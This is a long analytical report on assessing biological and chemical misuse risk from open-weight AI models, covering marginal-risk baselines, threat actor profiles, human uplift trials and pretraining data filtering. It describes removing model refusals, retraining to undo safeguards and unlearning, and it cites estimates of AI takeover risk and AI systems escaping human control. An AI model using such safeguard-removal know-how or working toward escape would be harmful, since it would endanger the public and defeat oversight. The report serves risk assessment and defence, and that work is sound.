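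*marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, adds that developers can shrink the marginal risk of each release by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. In the example, two releases of 5 points each would both have failed the review, while five releases of 2 points pass and add the same 10 points in total. The total risk rises faster when there are several developers. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, it rises by about 10%, although each can truthfully describe its own share as small.

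This worry now extends beyond critics of the industry. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI helped to write, warn that small increases in risk across successive releases can add up to a substantial one, as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Raman and colleagues accept other models as one baseline among several, but call it a "slippery slope" to judge an open-weight release only by comparison with earlier releases. One of their reasons is that a provider can quickly withdraw a closed model, while an open one stays in the baseline for good.

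Some companies have written the moving baseline into their safety policies. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, because the added risk from Anthropic would be small. OpenAI's policy had a similar provision, which required the company to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

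Under rules like these, the least careful developer can set the standard for everyone. Because no one can undo an open-weight release, it could be especially likely to lead other companies to drop safeguards. An assessment of the model alone would miss this effect.

Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulation does compare new systems with existing ones, but it requires them to be at least as safe as the state of the art, so the standard rises as the industry gets safer. A baseline made up of the riskiest available AI models would instead allow more risk as riskier models are released.

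### If equally capable models are already public

The main reply is that withholding one model achieves little when others like it are available. By the time the fifth model in the example is ready, anyone can download one that scores 58. Withholding the fifth would deny an attacker at most 2 points, and everyone else would lose any benefits it offered. The earlier releases may well have been a mistake, but blocking this one would not undo them.

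That reasoning depends on three conditions, which Williams and colleagues set out for a company considering lowering its safeguards. Attackers must know that the other model exists and can help them, they must be able to switch to it easily, and the two models together must be no more useful to them than either one alone. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, since models often have different strengths. A famous developer that publishes a model could therefore add some risk even if an obscure equivalent already exists.

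Where the conditions do hold, the reply is sound for a single decision. It is a poor rule for a whole industry, because all five developers in the example could have used it, and each would have been nearly right. In an invented case about AI systems that escape human control, a commenter on *marginal risk is bs* calculated that two developers would together create an 86.4% chance of disaster, and a third would add less than 3 percentage points. The third developer's small contribution does not make the total risk tolerable.

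An assessor therefore needs two baselines. A fixed baseline, such as web search or the models of a stated year, shows how far the danger has grown. A current baseline shows what withholding this particular model would achieve. If the danger has grown alarmingly but withholding the model would achieve almost nothing, the remaining options are mostly measures outside the model, such as stronger defences against biological attack.

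The most important decision therefore comes before the first dangerous model is public. Raman and colleagues want developers to leave a margin of safety for open-weight releases, for example by setting the limit at about half of human expert performance rather than at expert level. They think a small increase in risk should lead to further tests, but they would not treat every detectable increase as intolerable, since that would punish developers for testing carefully. Chen and Alaga ask developers to state which baseline they use and to be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

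### Weighing the deaths against the benefits

Even a reliable estimate of marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because a release also has benefits. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to weigh the two. It considers what would happen if open-weight models could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain CBRN weapons. When Anthropic released its closed model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model had this ability.

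Greenblatt's rough estimate was 100,000 additional deaths a year. This is an expected value, and most of it comes from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. He used COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, as a guide, and guessed that such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would add 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 takes an increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of a much worse pandemic. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage comes to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, and he doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large.

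Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, by reducing the risk that humans later lose control of much more powerful AI systems. Open weights help safety researchers outside the big companies and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, from takeover and other causes. With a world population of 8.2 billion, that is about 1.6 billion expected deaths. Preventing one in 16,000 of them would offset a year of the bioweapons toll.

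That ratio led Greenblatt to his conclusion, but it also makes the conclusion fragile, because nobody can measure whether open weights lower the risk of takeover by one part in 16,000, leave it unchanged or raise it. He acknowledged that open weights might also speed up the development of dangerous AI. Someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely, or expects governments and companies to handle the danger well, would have much less reason to accept the deaths.

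Greenblatt did not campaign for release. He described it as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and thought it would be aggressive for a company to make such a decision without a legitimate and impartial third party. But he also gave tactical advice that has no bearing on how dangerous the models are. He advised people who worry mainly about losing control of AI not to campaign against release, partly because a fight with supporters of open models would hurt them politically.

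Greenblatt expected open weights to become harmful on balance once models could greatly accelerate AI research or survive and spread on their own, and probably also once they could speed up research into new biological weapons. Some people argue for opposing earlier releases anyway, to set a precedent. Greenblatt was unpersuaded, since this would mean a major fight over a demand that its own supporters only half believed in. The moving-baseline problem suggests he dismissed the argument too quickly. If each release makes the next one easier to justify, a refusal that achieves little by itself may still keep the baseline from rising.

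The death toll can also be questioned. One reader of the post calculated from the record since 1900 that epidemics and pandemics kill an average of 2.36 million people a year, scaled to today's population, so Greenblatt's figure would add about 4%. The reader could not say whether that was too high or too low. Greenblatt believed that relevant experts would give similar estimates, but the formal models he knew of were unpublished.

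Raman and colleagues reject this kind of trade for intolerable risks, which they believe no benefit could justify. They would allow regulators to weigh risks against benefits only below that level. People who would die in a pandemic have not agreed to this trade, and the researchers and companies who gain most from open weights would bear only a small part of the harm.

Greenblatt's figures depend on his baseline, a world that has no such open models and in which closed models are well protected. His estimate of 100,000 deaths therefore covers the whole class of models, and he did not estimate how many deaths one more release would add. Once the first such model is public, each equivalent one adds fewer deaths but also less safety research, because researchers already have weights to study. Greenblatt also conceded that the benefits of open models would be substantially lower if AI companies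 gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models.

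## Whom is the model assumed to help, and how is the help measured?

How much a model helps depends on who uses it. It could teach a beginner a great deal but add nothing to what a specialist knows, or save a specialist months of work but give a beginner instructions they can't follow. Any claim about this help therefore needs a threat actor profile, which states the skills, resources and time that the assessment assumes the person or group has. Assessments usually measure the help as uplift, which is how much better such people do at a task with the model than with the other tools available to them.

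Testers have to define the actor's profile first because most other decisions depend on it, including whom they recruit, what equipment they provide and how long they let people work. The profile also affects how they score automated tests. For example, testers may let a model attempt a task 100 times and count a single success as a pass. That is realistic for an actor with the time and money to check 100 attempts, but it exaggerates the danger from someone who would give up after five.

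### Beginners or trained scientists?

People who study this risk disagree about who would gain most from a model. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, say that existing biosecurity tests concentrate on sophisticated threats and ignore differences between attackers. A state programme already has a lot of expertise and would ask a model detailed questions about new techniques, while a small group of extremists would ask much more basic ones. They argue that assessors should pay close attention to low-skilled actors because these actors are more likely to attempt a biological attack, have more to gain from a model's help, and could still do substantial harm. But the questions that would help such people may be the same ones an innocent beginner asks.

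*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests instead that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A beginner has more room to improve but may be unable to use the help. Nearly all the published trials recruited novices, so if people with some training gain more, these trials did not test the group that assessors should worry about most.

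### Six attributes of a threat actor

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang's 2026 master's project at Tsinghua University, divides a threat actor's profile into six attributes. Each attribute has four or five levels, and the assessor picks one level or a range.

| Attribute | What the assessor states | What it affects in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | How well the actor can use, run or modify an AI model | How hard testers work to get the best out of the model |
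| Prior domain knowledge | What the actor already knows about the relevant science | Whom testers recruit |
| Organisational capacity | Whether the actor works alone or in an organised group | Whether participants work alone or share the work over several sessions |
| Operational infrastructure | Which facilities and equipment the actor already has | Which software and equipment participants may use |
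| Financial capacity | How much the actor can spend on further resources | How large the testing budget should be |
| Time horizon | How long the actor will keep trying, including preparation | How long the study lasts |

Describing a potential misuser by separate attributes, such as expertise and funding, is more informative than using a label such as "moderately capable". A trained scientist with little money and a well-funded group with no scientific background might both fit that label, but they need different kinds of help. To study the scientist, testers should recruit people with scientific expertise and test whether the model is a useful collaborator. A study of second-year undergraduates would be more relevant to the well-funded group.

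The six attributes describe what an actor can do but leave out motive. Ackerman and colleagues argue that the assessment should also include motive, because access to a capable model could make someone more confident of success and therefore more willing to try.

### Why state the profile in advance?

Zhang compares the profile to the plans that medical researchers and economists register before a trial, which set out what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Without such a plan, researchers could look at the data, pick an outcome that supports their preferred conclusion, and present it as the one they had meant to test. An AI developer could similarly run a test and decide afterwards which kind of attacker it was about.

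Zhang proposes that developers describe in their safety policies the actors they worry about, and then explain in each model's documentation how the tests matched those descriptions. An independent body would check both, and a public registry, which does not exist yet, would record the descriptions before anyone knew the test results.

Current practice falls far short of this. In April 2026, Zhang compared the published safety policies of twelve developers. Amazon's describes the CBRN actor as "a non-subject matter expert", and that of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, refers to someone with only introductory biology experience. Microsoft's distinguishes people with a general scientific education from experts with doctorates. The policies from Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe a CBRN actor. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published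 such descriptions, although they have the least control over who uses their models.

Companies may have good reasons to worry about different attackers. Zhang argues that a common scheme can allow for this, because developers can use the same attributes without agreeing on the levels, and that it would make their disagreements visible. At present, two companies that both report a small marginal risk may be describing the risk from quite different people. Registration would not stop a company from choosing a conveniently unskilled attacker, but it would let outsiders see and criticise the choice. An open-weight developer also has little excuse for considering only one profile, because beginners, experts and organised groups can all download the same file.

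### Three ways of testing

Assessors use three main methods, and each involves different assumptions about the person using the model.

| Method | What testers do | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Give the model fixed questions or computer-based tasks | How capable the model is, and how it compares with others | Whether a person could put its abilities to use |
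| Expert red-teaming | Ask specialists to act as attackers and probe the model | That the model has a particular dangerous ability | How often less skilled users would get the same help |
| Human uplift trials | Compare people who have the model with similar people who do not | How much the model helps people like the participants | How much it would help other people, or how much a newer model would help |

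An automated test involves no user, and its total score can mislead. Ackerman and colleagues give the example of a model that fails three-quarters of a test's questions. If the quarter it gets right all concern the same task, the model may be more dangerous than its score suggests.

Red-teaming can uncover abilities that nobody thought to write a question about, but its results depend heavily on who does it. A specialist recognises a wrong answer and knows what to ask next, so a novice may not succeed with a model where a specialist does. If one team finds nothing alarming, a more skilled or more patient team still might.

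Uplift trials come closest to measuring what assessors want to know. But they can miss a real effect if they have too few participants, and early trials show how easily this can happen.

### The RAND study of 2023 models

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, January 2024) reports the best-known early trial. The researchers randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from summer 2023. They found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the model made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time.

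This is weak evidence either way about whether the model made a difference. A study with ten people in each group could easily miss a doubling of the success rate. If a model raised people's chance of completing a task from 20% to 40%, the group with the model would still do no better than the other group in more than a fifth of such studies. Even the expected result, four successes against two, gives a p-value of 0.63 on a standard test, almost the same as RAND's.

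RAND concludes in its summary that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk", so they may have changed it by too little for the study to measure. The result is best read as evidence against a very large effect from 2023 models, and it has little bearing on the models of late 2026.

### Amazon's study of written plans

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe a much larger study that Amazon carried out on an unreleased model with the research firm Nemesys Insights. They invited more than 7,000 people, and 527 took part. The participants had limited training in the relevant science, and the researchers set the limits separately for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Within each of these four domains, they divided participants into three groups of 35 to 49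 people:

- The crossover group made a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second.
- The control group made a plan without the model and did not return for the second day.
- The treatment group made a plan with the model from the start and did not return either.

Everyone working without the model could use an ordinary search engine. The researchers tested whether the model helped people write a new plan by comparing the treatment group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two groups. They tested whether it helped people improve an existing plan by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans with the same people's first-day plans.

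Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which people had written with the model's help. At least four experts rated each plan, and the researchers brought in another when their ratings disagreed too much. The team called the uplift material only if the difference was statistically significant and at least 10% of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans.

Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift in one of the four domains. They also found that, in at least one domain, the model made one kind of plan significantly better and the other significantly worse. Most earlier studies measured only new plans, so they could not have detected this difference.

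When judging individual answers, the experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the domain. Yet three of the four domains showed no confirmed material uplift. Expert-level answers are evidently not enough to make a non-expert's plan much better than one written with a search engine.

A weakness of the design is that nobody revised a plan without the model. People in the crossover group had a second day to think, so some of their improvement might have come from the extra time. The researchers' rule partly makes up for this by also requiring uplift in the new plans, where everyone had one day. Requiring two positive results is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it also makes a real effect easier to miss, which may be the worse mistake when the weapons could kill many people.

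No one carried out any of the plans, so the grades are experts' predictions of what would have worked. Gupta and colleagues accept this as an unavoidable limit of such research. A positive result therefore shows that the model improved plans on paper, but does not show that it would lead to more successful attacks.

Amazon responded by adding training data aimed at the problem and updating the filters around the model. When it repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. An open-weight developer, however, could not rely on the same result without also testing modified versions of the model.

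### A small trial of an open-weight model

Reflection AI ran its own trial before releasing Beam. It recruited 20 people with no scientific or technical degree and gave ten of them Beam and the other ten Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. Participants had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical biological task using only their assigned model, and they did no laboratory work. An outside firm designed the scoring with specialists.

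Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points. Reflection AI rightly warned that the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. It still concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, and used the trial to support its judgement that Beam adds no material biological risk compared with other open-weight models.

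The trial cannot support the claim that neither model helps, because every participant had a model. Without a group that had only the internet, no one can tell whether the two people who scored points with Kimi K3 would have done so without it. The comparison with Kimi K3 does address the added risk of releasing Beam, but ten people per group is too few to settle that question. The task was also so hard for these participants that almost everyone failed, which made any difference hard to detect. The results apply only to people without scientific training, and someone with a biology degree might have got much more out of either model.

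Reflection AI treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several and says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Trials in real laboratories

Planning an experiment and doing one are different skills, so two research teams have tested novices in working laboratories. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers randomly divided ten employees with no laboratory experience into two groups and asked them to complete a common, safe procedure over three days. One group had the internet, and the other also had an OpenAI model. On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it.

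The success rate was three times as high with the model, but in groups this small, a gap that wide in either direction would appear by chance about half the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should not depend on statistical significance at all, because people differ too much and the studies will usually be too small. They recommend starting from an explicit threat actor profile, recording in detail where people succeed or fail, and trying to understand how the model helps. Such observations could well improve safeguards, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model still needs an estimate of the effect's size, which a study of ten people cannot provide.

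Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest laboratory trial to date in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resembled a complex biological workflow. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

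Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with models, with a plausible range from 0.74 (less likely with models) to 2.62.

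The trial had less statistical power than its designers intended because the work was much harder than expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters, whom the team surveyed separately, had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Although it had more than seven times as many participants as Reflection AI's trial, it could still have missed an important effect.

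The trial did produce a rough upper limit, which the smaller studies could not. Models from mid-2025 probably did not make this sort of novice more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the figure as a worst case. The trial left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and people may become better at using models, which are also improving.

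*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives reason to take that warning seriously. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks from the trial and found that the 2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and had handled poorly worded questions less well. Bad advice therefore contributed to the limited uplift, along with participants' lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift. It might, but they could not determine how many of the people who received bad advice would have failed anyway. Better answers in the old conversations also do not show that participants would get better results in the lab.

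The reanalysis also affects the dispute over tacit knowledge. The trial cannot settle whether a lack of hands-on skill keeps novices from succeeding, because it tested inexperienced people and error-prone advisers at the same time. Some people had nevertheless taken it as confirmation. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, warn biosecurity professionals against relying too heavily on laboratory inexperience for protection.

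### Why results on a computer look so different

Results for computer-based work are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems for up to 13 hours at a time. Those with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts who had not used AI on three of the four problem sets with expert scores.

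These were mostly test questions that models could already answer well, so a novice could improve a great deal just by passing on a model's answer. The models often scored higher on their own than the people using them did. Uplift trials in general measure what participants get out of a model, and unpractised participants may get less than the model could provide. An assessor who wants to know the most a model could contribute also has to test the model on its own.

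The laboratory and computer results are compatible. In 2025, models helped greatly with problems that can be solved by writing text or code, but their help with physical work was modest and uncertain. The computer result should not be used to estimate how many more people could make a weapon. It still matters despite the laboratory result, because some of the work that leads to physical harm is done on a computer.

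### Can testing ever show that a model is safe?

In February 2026 David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". He did not expect any amount of investment to solve this in the foreseeable future. Zhang recounts that in the same month Anthropic acknowledged that, despite extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also warned that clearly ruling out the next level of capability might soon be "difficult or impossible" with current methods.

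The argument depends on success being more informative than failure. If someone succeeds at a dangerous task with a model's help and people without it fail, the testers have learned that the model can help. If everyone fails, the model may be unable to do the task, or the participants may have asked the wrong questions, run out of time, or lacked a tool that a real attacker would have. Each of these explanations is plausible in at least one of the trials above.

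The problem also gets worse as models improve. A poor score on biology questions offers some reassurance, but the open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison all beat the typical expert on practical questions about human pathogens. When models score this well, assessors have to depend on trials with people, which are far harder to interpret.

A trial can be useful without giving absolute proof. If it is large enough, it can show that any effect is probably smaller than some limit, as Hong and colleagues' did, and a government or company can decide whether that limit is tolerable. But the limit applies only to the people, tasks and models in the trial. A limit for novices using mid-2025 models does not show how much a model from late 2026 would help a state programme, which was the sort of actor Anthropic was worried about.

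Zhang proposes defining the actor more precisely. A developer that cannot honestly call its model safe might still have good evidence that the model gives little help to a lone beginner with a few weeks and little money. Reporting this narrower finding would be useful, and would also show which actors the developer had not tested for. Gupta and colleagues add that testers should set their thresholds before collecting data, so that a company cannot explain away an unwelcome result.

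Krueger's claim that tests can show danger also needs some qualification. In Amazon's study, a positive result meant that experts preferred the plans people wrote with a model. This is a good reason to add safeguards and test again, but it does not show that anyone could carry out the plans. Such tests are better at showing where to be careful than at measuring how much harm would follow.

These limits matter more for open weights than for closed models. Anthropic tested its closed model Claude Opus 4 in trials with only about eight to ten people. The trials found notable uplift, which helped persuade the company to put the model in a stricter safety category. An open-weight developer with the same doubts cannot add protections after release, so it has to decide beforehand how much uncertainty to accept on everyone else's behalf.

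## What can be assessed during design and training?

A developer makes some of the decisions that matter most for misuse before there is a model to test: what the model is for, how capable it should be, what it will learn from, and whether to publish the weights. An assessor at this stage can examine only plans and data, so any conclusion about risk is a forecast. The forecast is still worth making because these decisions are the hardest to reverse. Tse and colleagues want open-weight developers to analyse, before development starts, the choices that will affect the model's risk after the weights are public and that nobody can revise by then.

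### Decisions that come before the model

A model's purpose limits which precautions its developer can take. The developer of a general chatbot can leave a hazardous area of biology out of the training data and still have a useful product, but this is much less feasible for a specialised model designed for work in biology. The tools planned for a model also affect how well this precaution works, since a model that can search the web may find facts that were left out of its training data.

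To assess expected capability, Tse and colleagues ask developers to estimate the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They cite evidence that the gap widens as models get larger. A developer planning an open release should therefore decide how large to make the model, and how much effort to put into safety, based on what the model could do without its safeguards.

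The estimate will be rough because, as Casper and colleagues point out, no one yet has a practical theory for predicting which abilities a model will develop from a given design and set of training data.

The release plan affects how much of the protection against misuse has to come from training. If a developer trains a closed model on almost everything, relies on outer filters, and later publishes the weights, the filters are lost but the model still contains whatever it learned. Tse and colleagues say developers should repeat their tests when the release plan changes, or when there are material changes to the training data, the later stages of training, the model's architecture, or its ability to use tools or act as an agent.

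### Why training data matters more for open weights

Language models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the first phase, in which they learn from trillions of tokens. The developer then trains the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves most of the knowledge in the weights, where someone who gets past the refusals can still use it.

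Researchers have tried to remove particular knowledge from finished models, a technique known as unlearning. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a search for a method that a developer could apply after a test revealed a dangerous ability, that would withstand deliberate tampering, and that would leave other skills intact, including dual-use ones. No method met all three requirements in the experiments, which used harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities. Tse and colleagues cite other research in which unlearning hid the knowledge instead of removing it.

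If removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model is unreliable, the alternative is not to teach it in the first place. Tse and colleagues call precautions at this stage "uniquely durable" because a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. But a user might still be able to teach the model that capability, so the realistic aim, as with other safeguards inside a model, is to make this as expensive as possible without destroying useful skills.

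### How data curation works and where it goes wrong

Data curation means choosing and filtering what a model is trained on. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so developers use automatic filters. In a common two-stage design, a quick check passes most documents and a small AI model decides which of the rest to keep.

Every filter misses some hazardous material and discards some harmless material. Because hazardous documents are rare, even an accurate filter can discard far more harmless text than hazardous text. For example, if one million documents in a collection of one billion are hazardous, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would discard 950,000 hazardous documents and about 10 million harmless ones.

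| | Filter removes | Filter keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmless documents | 9,990,000 | 989,010,000 |

More than 90% of the discarded documents are harmless, and 50,000 hazardous ones still remain in the training data. A stricter filter would miss fewer hazardous documents but discard more harmless text, much of it probably on related subjects that doctors and biologists care about.

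The effect of the documents a filter misses is hard to estimate, because models can learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that the early language model GPT-2 learned basic French from short quotations in its English training documents. Casper and colleagues ask whether dangerous abilities could also emerge from documents that a filter was right to approve, which remains an open question.

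Internet text comes in many languages, and a filter that works well in English may miss the same material in another. Context matters too, because a passage that would help an attacker may also be ordinary teaching material.

Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its data filter did not work, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. This is a strong reason to assess the filter before training starts, although a filter that looks accurate on sample documents may still fail to limit what the model learns.

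### What filtering has achieved in language models

In *Deep Ignorance*, the most informative public test so far, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from unfiltered data, and others from data without the documents that a filter had flagged as related to biological threats. The models all trained on the same total amount of text, so the researchers could attribute differences between them mainly to the filtering.

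To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used harmless questions on related biology. The public version of this test was easy to cheat, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

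The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version. Their general knowledge and common-sense reasoning did not appear to decline. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, so the main drawback was lost text. The stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training, many of them harmless. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that losing so much data may affect a model in ways that standard tests do not detect.

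Safeguards added after training initially worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on the ordinary multiple-choice questions. But the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much deliberate retraining as models with the best later safeguards. They were also unaffected by fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly weakened the later safeguards. Filtering could therefore prevent some of the damage that well-intentioned fine-tuning does to other safeguards.

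O'Brien and colleagues interpret the "ten times" figure cautiously, because the retraining was not very large in absolute terms and anyone able to do some of it could probably afford more. They suspect that suitable training data would be harder to obtain than computing power, because preparing it takes money and expert knowledge, but they did not test this.

Filtering also did not stop a model from answering correctly when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore regain much of what its developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the passage directly, so the model would add little. As with other public information, this argument is more convincing for single facts than for sustained help. A model with knowledge of the field may also search it better, as human experts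 do, but Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had compared models with and without such knowledge on complex tasks with search tools.

Combining filtering with a later safeguard worked better than either alone, and the later safeguard made models less able to use hazardous passages supplied to them, but no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried. Teaching models false information about the hazardous subjects brought no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores.

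These results come from small models that were not trained as chatbots or agents. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters. The test also measured factual knowledge, not uplift.

### Finer filters and larger models

Two 2026 studies suggest that developers could improve on simple filtering. Both used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, partly because small models are too weak to have dangerous abilities worth measuring.

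Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from training documents instead of discarding whole documents. This preserved more of the models' knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared each with models trained on unfiltered text. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents weakened the model less, to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

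Both kinds of filtering were more effective in larger models. That is encouraging, but even the largest model was tiny by current standards. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether bigger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, which is evidence against the worry that a model has to understand a danger in order to refuse to help with it. Earlier research on toxic language had found the opposite, that filtering made it harder to teach models to respond well. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can keep out precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small share of documents. They suggest filtering works less well against a tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests because that tendency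 doesn't depend on precise knowledge and can't be traced to a small set of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. If this is right, filtering is more promising for CBRN knowledge than for most other sources of harm.

The second study, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), filtered the data and also trained the model to perform badly on medical text throughout pretraining. To match an unfiltered model at predicting such text, the one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much retraining on medical text as a model with filtering alone. Timing may matter for other safety measures too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found benefits from introducing safety-related data at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way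 through, although it studied general harms, not CBRN knowledge. Tse and colleagues mention a more ambitious idea, in which the developer confines selected abilities to separate parts of the model and withholds those parts at release. This has been shown only at small scale so far.

### Why filtering did less in gpt-oss

The evidence from a large commercial model is less encouraging. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI used filters built for GPT-4o to remove hazardous biosecurity material from the training data for gpt-oss, and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. To test whether this made a difference, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. With refusals removed, gpt-oss scored about as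 well on biology as expected from its general ability.

Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering brought no "easy wins", though they suggest one possible consolation, that an attacker might not gain much by putting biology data back.

The comparison is a weak test of filtering in general. It mostly tests the effect of halving the datasets, which is the difference Wallace and colleagues describe between the two models' training data. A model may well learn the same facts from the remaining half. O'Brien and colleagues removed all the documents that their filter flagged, and compared models that were otherwise almost identical. Casper and colleagues interpret the conflicting results as a sign that the details of a filter matter a great deal. They add that precise comparisons are difficult because developers often don't report how much data they filtered or how much computing power they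 used to do it. For an assessor, the statement "we filtered the training data" could therefore describe a strong safeguard or one with no measurable effect.

At least one open-weight developer is similarly cautious. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 after the company released its Inkling models, argues that much biological knowledge rests on specific experimental findings that a model can learn only from particular documents, not work out by general reasoning. If so, a developer could withhold those documents from training without making the model less intelligent. But the company concedes that a capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge anyway, and that dangerous knowledge may be too hard to separate cleanly from ordinary knowledge. It calls the approach "an active research question rather than an established solution".

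### Specialised biology models

Some biological AI models learn mainly from biological data, such as gene or protein sequences, instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to study and design biological molecules. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) explains that developers usually release these models with open weights, and that the models are easier to train, share and modify than leading language models because they are smaller. Some developers have excluded hazardous data from training and cited this as a reason why publishing the weights is acceptable.

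*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examines whether that reasoning holds when people can modify the model. Its computer-based tests, called BioRiskEval, measure three abilities relevant to misuse. The researchers applied them mainly to one well-known model whose developers had excluded some hazardous data. They compared the model's abilities before and after modification, and also looked for relevant information inside the model as originally released.

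Wei and colleagues concluded that current data filtering may not be particularly effective on its own, and they warn against relying on it as the only safeguard. In some cases the model quickly regained what its developers had tried to exclude, and some of the relevant information appeared to be in the model already. In other cases recovery was much slower or did not happen, and some of the model's predictions still agreed only weakly with laboratory measurements after modification.

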